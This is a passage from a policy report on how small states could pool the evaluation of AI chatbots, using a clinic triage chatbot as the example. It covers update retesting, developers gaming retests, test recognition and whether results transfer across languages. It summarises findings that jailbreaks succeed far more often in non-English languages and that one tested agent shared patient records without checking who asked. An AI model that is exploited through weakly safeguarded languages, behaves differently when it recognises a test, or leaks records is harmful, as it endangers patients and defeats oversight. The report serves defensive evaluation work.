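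Clinics would report missed emergencies to a shared database. Using the earlier illustrative figures, the pool would record about 20 a month, and an update that doubled the rate would raise that to about 40. Ong and colleagues warn that when reporting is voluntary, doctors report too few problems, and do so late. The ministries could reduce this problem by requiring hospitals to ask every emergency patient whether a chatbot had advised them first.

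When the evaluator confirms a serious fault, it should notify all thirty ministries at once, without waiting for proof that patients were harmed, as WHO does with medicines. Each ministry would need an official on call, including at weekends, with the authority to act. The notice should identify the affected version, describe the fault in a sentence or two and recommend a response. Each ministry would still decide for itself what to do, for example switch the chatbot off, return to the last approved version or have a nurse check every patient.

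### One model through a year of updates

Suppose a developer releases a new version of its model every eight weeks. The local firm wants to use each version in the triage chatbot, and the clinics keep using the last approved version until the next one passes.

| Week of release | What changes | What happens | Version in the clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First version | Full assessment; passes in week 6 | Version 1 from week 6 |
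| 8 | Small update | Retest; passes in week 9 | Version 2 from week 9 |
| 16 | Friendlier tone | Misses 23 of 300 new emergencies; the firm decides to skip it | Still version 2 |
| 24 | Developer corrects the fault | Retest; passes in week 25 | Version 4 from week 25 |
| 32 | New generation of model | Full assessment; passes in week 38 | Version 5 from week 38 |
| 40 | Small update | Retest; passes in week 41 | Version 6 from week 41 |
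| 48 | Small update | Retest; passes in week 49 | Version 7 from week 49 |

In week 44 the daily check suggests that a provider has switched to a compressed copy of version 6. The evaluator repeats the check, the provider admits the change, and the ministries suspend the chatbot. Nurses do all the triage for three days while the provider restores the approved version.

The newest version has approval for 28 of the 52 weeks, or 54% of the year. If the evaluator had done a full assessment every time, it would have had approval for only 10 weeks, or 19%. But the clinics have some approved version to use from week 6 onwards, except during the three-day suspension.

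This works only if the developer keeps offering old versions. The clinics use version 2 for nine weeks after version 3 replaces it, and version 4 for six weeks after version 5 comes out. The firm's contract should therefore guarantee access to each version for at least three months after the developer replaces it, and preferably six months, in case two updates fail in a row. An open-weight model wouldn't need this guarantee, because the ministry could keep its own copy.

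The two full assessments and five retests take 17 weeks of one team's time, compared with 42 weeks for seven full assessments. The same team could therefore follow three models instead of one, as long as the developers didn't all release new generations in the same month. AI developers don't promise release dates, whereas flu regulators know each year when the new strains will arrive.

### Can developers game the procedure?

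A developer that wants to avoid a six-week assessment could split one large change into several small ones. Suppose each update raises the rate of missed emergencies by half a percentage point. If the evaluator compares each version only with the previous one, every update looks harmless, but six of them raise the rate from 4% to 7%.

Medical devices already face the problem of small changes adding up, because the American route based on substantial equivalence allows long chains of comparisons. Ong and colleagues report that almost two-thirds of AI medical software has taken this route. According to FDA guidance, the agency limits the problem for devices with change plans by requiring developers to compare a later device with the version it authorised before any planned changes. IPA asks developers who repeat the maintenance procedure to check the total change since the original certificate,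 and CCDB treats a set of minor changes as major if their combined effect is major.

An AI evaluator should therefore compare each version with both the baseline and the previous version, and keep the 5% limit fixed. In the example, the third update would put the true rate above the limit. A retest with 300 new cases could easily miss that, so the evaluator should also do a full assessment at least once a year. It shouldn't penalize developers just for updating often, because releasing software in small changes is often safer.

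A developer could also train its model on earlier cases to do better on the retest. To reduce this risk, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private. If each of the thirty countries contributed ten of the 300 new emergencies for each retest, five retests a year would require 50 cases per country, which a few doctors could manage.

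The old cases would still help catch a developer that had tuned its model to them. If the chatbot misses 2% of the old emergencies but 7% of new ones meant to be equally difficult, the evaluator has good reason to suspect tuning. The new cases might instead be harder than intended, which the evaluator could check by giving both sets to another company's model that has seen neither.

Private cases don't help if the model recognises the test. Nurses acting as patients could make the test harder to recognise, especially if they forget symptoms or change the subject. The evaluator could also use reports from the clinics. If a version that missed 4% of emergencies in the retest misses 8% of those that hospitals later confirm, the ministries should trust the hospitals' figure.

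## Would results obtained elsewhere hold in a small state's own languages and conditions?

The triage chatbot could do worse in the clinics than in the test, even if the shared evaluator tests it properly, keeps the approval current and confirms that the clinics run the approved version. The patients may speak a different language, have different diseases or live much further from a hospital. A vaccine and a malaria test show how large such differences can be.

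### Two medical products that did worse elsewhere

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. Two vaccines against it, Rotarix and RotaTeq, came into use in 2006. They give 83% to 91% protection in high-income countries, according to *Effectiveness of Monovalent Rotavirus Vaccine in Mozambique*, but trials in Africa found less. Rotarix had an efficacy of 76.9% in South Africa and 49.4% in Malawi, and RotaTeq's ranged from 63.9% in Kenya to 17.6% in Mali. In Mozambique, the estimated protection against hospital admission was 35%, but the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 66%.

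The vaccines were the same, so checking that they matched would have found nothing wrong. Researchers suspect the difference lies in the children, because malnutrition, other gut infections and antibodies from the mother can all make an oral vaccine less effective.

WHO at first recommended rotavirus vaccines only for regions with good trial results. It extended the recommendation to all countries in 2009, after a trial in Malawi and South Africa. Its advisers also said that countries could apply a trial's result to other populations with similar child mortality, according to *Health and economic impact of rotavirus vaccination in GAVI-eligible countries*. Malawi's neighbours therefore didn't each need their own trial. More than 112 countries have introduced the vaccines, according to *Understanding Rotavirus Vaccine Efficacy and Effectiveness in Countries with High Child Mortality* (Varghese,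 Kang and Steele, 2022).

*Rotavirus vaccine and diarrhea mortality* argues that using a weaker vaccine made sense in poorer countries because they had more deaths to prevent. Suppose rotavirus would kill 100 of every 100,000 children in one country and 2 in another. A vaccine with 50% protection would prevent 50 deaths per 100,000 children in the first country, while one with 90% protection would prevent fewer than 2 in the second. Likewise, a chatbot that does worse in a village than in a city could still be worth having in the village, provided the ministry knows how much worse it is.

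The malaria tests failed more completely. Many rapid tests look for HRP2, a protein that the most dangerous malaria parasite normally makes. Some parasites have lost the gene for it, so a patient can be seriously ill and still test negative. In 2015, five of Eritrea's six regions reported negative results in patients whose parasites were visible under a microscope. These reports led the health ministry to investigate, and it found no defect in the tests and no mistakes by the people using them (Berhane, Russom and colleagues, 2017, *Rapid diagnostic tests failing to detect Plasmodium falciparum infections in Eritrea*).

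A survey of infected patients at two hospitals the next year found that the parasites lacked the HRP2 gene in 21 of 26 patients at one (81%) and 10 of 24 at the other (42%), according to *Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum*. HRP2 tests missed every one of these infections. *Epidemiology of mutant Plasmodium falciparum parasites lacking histidine-rich protein 2/3 genes* reports that Eritrea stopped using HRP2 tests. WHO now advises countries to switch tests if such deletions cause 5% of cases to be missed. A 2022 survey, *Widespread pfhrp2/3 deletions and HRP2-based false-negative results in southern Ethiopia*, found the same problem outside Eritrea.

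A foreign laboratory couldn't have found this fault without Eritrean parasites. Eritrea found it because some clinics had microscopes and could compare a second result with the first, and because staff reported the differences to a ministry that could act on them.

### What the joint tests found across languages

The international network's multilingual exercise of February 2025 tested two models in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Some prompts asked for help with crimes, breaches of privacy or copyright violations, and others were jailbreaks, meant to trick a model into ignoring its rules. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human markers accepted, on average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. In every language, both models' results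 were within about 10–15% of their English results.

Jailbreaks produced much larger gaps. On one model they succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. The Korean institute compared the same jailbreaks in Korean and English and found 98 cases where the jailbreak worked only in Korean and 29 where it worked only in English. But on privacy, both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

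In the agent exercise of July 2025, two models were tested with simulated tools on 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. The tasks covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. A model passed, for example, by refusing a malicious request or by finishing a harmless one without leaking anything. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for the larger closed model and 23% for the smaller open-weight one.

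The choice of model mattered more than the language. In Kiswahili, the larger model passed 51% of tasks and the smaller one 20%. The smaller model refused none of the 29 openly malicious requests for sensitive information. The larger model sometimes shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who was asking.

The models in both exercises are now old, and the best recent ones do much better. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on safe and unsafe requests in ten African languages and in English translation. Another model scored the answers out of 100.

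| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 46.3 | 82.2 | 24.2 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna's lead may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the marking, comes from the same company. But the three lowest-scoring models in the table are open-weight, and the smallest ones, which are the cheapest to run, lose the most safety outside English. This is a problem for a ministry that wants to keep a model on its own computers.

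*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) found a similar split between models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores in English and across a four-language set that included English. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 in English to 0.53 across all four languages. A quarter of the prompts were in English, so its average in the other three languages must have been about 0.49.

One explanation is that a model can understand a harmful request in a language without having learned to refuse it in that language. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) looked inside models for the pattern of activity that accompanies a refusal in English. For harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, less than 10% of that pattern remained in most combinations of model and language. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reaches much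 the same conclusion.

Training on local examples can help. When Azime and colleagues trained one small model on their examples, its score for telling safe from unsafe requests in African languages rose from 75.5% to 86.8%. But *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports that a version of a Tamil model still complied with one kind of request after being trained on 47 examples of refusing it. A ministry should therefore ask for test results in its own language, even if the firm says it has trained the model for that language.

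### Is the model worse, or the test?

A low score in Kiswahili could mean that the chatbot gives worse advice in that language, but it could also result from badly translated questions or a marker who didn't understand the answers. A high score can be just as misleading as a low one.

Both joint exercises compared automated judges with human markers. In the multilingual exercise, the judges and markers disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in Kiswahili. In the agent exercise, which used two judges, disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili across most types of task, and reached about 40% in Kiswahili. The average across languages was about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. An automated judge that is reliable on ordinary questions in a language therefore can't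 be assumed to be reliable on agents' long records of actions.

The automated judges were usually too lenient. On one set of 400 Japanese answers, the human markers found 81 unacceptable, and the judge passed 40 of those. A common reason was that the model gave a warning and then helped anyway.

This can hide a real difference between languages. Let *f* be the true share of bad answers, *s* the share of bad answers that the judge catches, and *w* the share of good answers that it wrongly fails. The judge reports a failure rate of

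*f* × *s* + (1 − *f*) × *w*.

Suppose a chatbot gives 10% bad answers in English and 15% in Kiswahili. The judge catches 90% of the bad answers in English but only 50% in Kiswahili, and wrongly fails 2% of good answers in both. It therefore fails 10.8% of all answers in English and 9.2% in Kiswahili, which makes the chatbot look safer in Kiswahili even though it gives more bad answers there. These figures are illustrative, though the 50% is close to what happened in Japanese. If human markers check a sample, the evaluator can estimate how often the judge catches bad answers and how often it wrongly fails good ones, then calculate the true 15%.

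A model can also look safe because its command of a language is poor. Some Telugu answers were unrelated to the question, and the human marker labelled many of them harmless because they contained nothing dangerous. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance". A chatbot that responds to a request for poison with nonsense hasn't refused, and it may respond the same way to a question about chest pain. The opposite error could occur in the agent exercise, where an agent that failed a harmless task for technical reasons sometimes counted as unsafe. An evaluator should therefore score safety and usefulness separately.

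Researchers often don't check automated judges against human judgment where it matters most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used automated judges in multilingual work. Eight did not compare the judge with human marks or agreed answers, and three of those eight used it in languages with little training data. Another paper built a judge for five languages but checked it only in English.

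The triage chatbot's three recommendations are easy to score, but translating the test cases can still distort the results. If a patient would describe her chest pain with a local idiom and the translator uses the textbook term instead, the test becomes easier than real use in the clinic. Native speakers should write some of the cases from scratch.

### Beyond language

The same answer can be legal in one country and illegal in another, even in the same language. The Canadian institute, which marked the Cantonese answers, noticed that one prompt asked for help in copying a work by T. S. Eliot. The copyright had already expired in Canada, so helping would have been legal there. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test in ten African languages built on questions from local experts, suggests a way to handle such differences. It checks each conversation against a written policy, so a ministry could in principle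 replace that policy with its own rules on, say, patient privacy.

Fraud also varies from place to place. One task in the agent exercise required the model to invent an identity and apply for a US Social Security number. A fraudster in Nairobi would probably be more likely to target a mobile-money account. Kenya wrote ten tasks, about an eighth of the fraud tasks. Ten tasks are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably, since an agent that fails five of them could have a true rate from about 19% to 81%. But they can reveal a type of fraud that the other institutes had missed, and those institutes can then write more tasks like them.

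Adan and colleagues call this kind of contribution "content authority" and distinguish it from authority over the framework, which includes deciding what counts as harm. A small state needs some say in the framework too, because evaluators can use the state's prompts and still mark the answers by another country's law.

The right answer to a triage question can depend on local health guidelines. A child with a mild fever might safely stay at home in Norway, but a child with the same fever in a malaria area should be tested promptly. If the shared evaluator used one set of correct answers for both places, that set would be wrong in one of them.

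A slow connection can make good advice dangerous. If the chatbot writes "You can stay at home, unless the pain spreads to your arm" and the connection fails halfway through, the patient may read only the first half. A test on a fast connection wouldn't reveal this problem. The local firm could reduce the risk by putting the warning first and sending each message only when it is complete.

Advice also depends on what help a patient can reach. "Call an ambulance" is poor advice in a village that has none. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) found that chatbots commonly gave generic or American contact details to people in a mental health crisis, even though the researchers ran the tests outside the United States. The developers of Agaram trained their model to give India's mental health helpline, but they still recommend that any application show the number itself instead of relying on the model.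 The local firm should likewise have its application show the nearest hospital's number, which a clerk can check in a minute.

### Which findings are likely to transfer?

| Finding from the shared evaluator | Would it hold in another country? | What to check locally |
|---|---|---|
| The model can break into a certain kind of computer system | Very likely, since an attacker can use the model in English | Whether local hospitals use that kind of system |
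| The chatbot mixes up two patients' records | Very likely, if the software is the same | Whether the clinics run the version tested |
| The model refuses harmful requests in English | Not reliably in languages with little training data | Refusals in each language the clinics use |
| The chatbot misses 4% of emergencies | Only where language, diseases and patients are similar | Local cases and hospital reports |
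| The chatbot gives correct legal advice and telephone numbers | No | The country's own laws and services |

Evidence that a model is dangerous generally transfers better than evidence that it is safe. If a model has helped a tester in London plan a cyber attack, it can probably do so anywhere, but its refusal of a request in English is weak evidence that it would refuse the same request in Hausa. Weak safeguards in Hausa also affect countries where nobody speaks it, because a criminal can translate a request into whichever language has the weakest safeguards. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the research, notes that models have complied in such languages with requests they refused in English. Larger states therefore have a selfish reason to pay for tests in small languages.

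For the triage chatbot, the shared evaluator could follow the rule that WHO's advisers used for rotavirus. It could test the chatbot in a few contrasting places, such as a city with good hospitals and a rural malaria area, and each ministry could use the result from the place most like its own. Nobody yet knows which similarities matter most for a chatbot, so the evaluator would have to revise how it grouped places as the clinics' reports came in.

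### What a small state has to keep

A ministry that relies on the shared evaluator still needs people who can read its reports. Two might be enough, one with clinical training and one who understands software. They should be able to notice, for example, that neither the joint exercises nor AfriGuard covered Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language. They should also ask whether native speakers marked any of the answers, which they can't learn from a sales brochure. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) discusses a system, advertised as covering 55 languages, that translates text messages to American emergency operators, and warns of common misconceptions about such technology.

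The ministry also needs its own small test set. Published safety tests for African languages typically have only a few hundred prompts per language, according to Azime and colleagues. AfriGuard is larger, with about 1,000 test prompts per language, each labelled by three native speakers, and *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) used 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in Hausa. A ministry could start with 300 cases: 100 emergencies, 100 ordinary complaints, and 100 covering local guidelines, fraud and sources of help. It should run each medical case in both English and the local language, as the Korean institute did with the jailbreaks, to separate the effect of language from the difficulty of the cases.

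A test on 100 emergencies can reliably catch only large problems. Suppose the shared evaluator found that the chatbot misses 4% of emergencies, and the ministry raises an alarm if it misses 9 or more of the 100 local ones. If the true local rate is also 4%, the chance of a false alarm is about 2%. If the local rate is 12%, the ministry has an 86% chance of noticing, but at 8% the chance is only 41%.

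The next step is a trial in real clinics, where a nurse sees every patient whatever the chatbot recommends. Four clinics might see 1,000 patients in three months. If 1% have an emergency, the trial would include only about ten such cases, far too few to measure how often the chatbot misses an emergency. But it would soon show whether patients understand the questions, how often the connection fails and whether people follow the advice.

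After the trial, the ministry depends on hospitals to report emergencies that the chatbot missed. The hospital's diagnosis serves as the check that microscopy provided in Eritrea, so someone has to compare it with the chatbot's advice.

Finally, the ministry's on-call official must be able to refuse the chatbot or switch it off, even if the shared evaluator has passed it, because the other work can only produce warnings.

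Here is what this might cost one ministry in a year. All the figures are invented, and salaries in particular vary a lot between countries.

| Local work | First chatbot | Each further chatbot that year |
|---|---|---|
| Two staff to read reports and run tests | $80,000 | – |
| Local test set of 300 cases, with three native speakers to mark answers | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Three-month trial in four clinics | $40,000 | $40,000 |
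| Incident reporting | $35,000 | $5,000 |
| Legal advice and an official on call | $15,000 | – |
| Total | $200,000 | $55,000 |

The $200,000 equals the local cost in the simple cost model for pooling, but most of it pays for things the ministry can reuse. A second chatbot costs about a quarter as much, as long as the two staff have time for it.

States with a common language could share some of this work. Seah and colleagues write that Kiswahili is a national and official language in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, and is common in Rwanda, Burundi and parts of the Democratic Republic of Congo. If five states split the cost of one 300-case test set, each would save $24,000, or 12% of its bill. They can't save much more, because each country still needs its own clinic trial and official.

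They would probably do better to keep spending $30,000 each and build a test set five times as large. With 500 emergencies and an alarm at 30 misses, the chance of noticing that the miss rate had doubled from 4% to 8% would rise from 41% to about 96%, with about the same risk of a false alarm. Each state would still have to write its own cases on law, guidelines and telephone numbers, and check that the shared Kiswahili sounds natural to its patients. A country whose main language no neighbour speaks would have to either pay for the larger set alone or accept that its own test will catch only the worst failures, and have a nurse check the chatbot's advice for longer.
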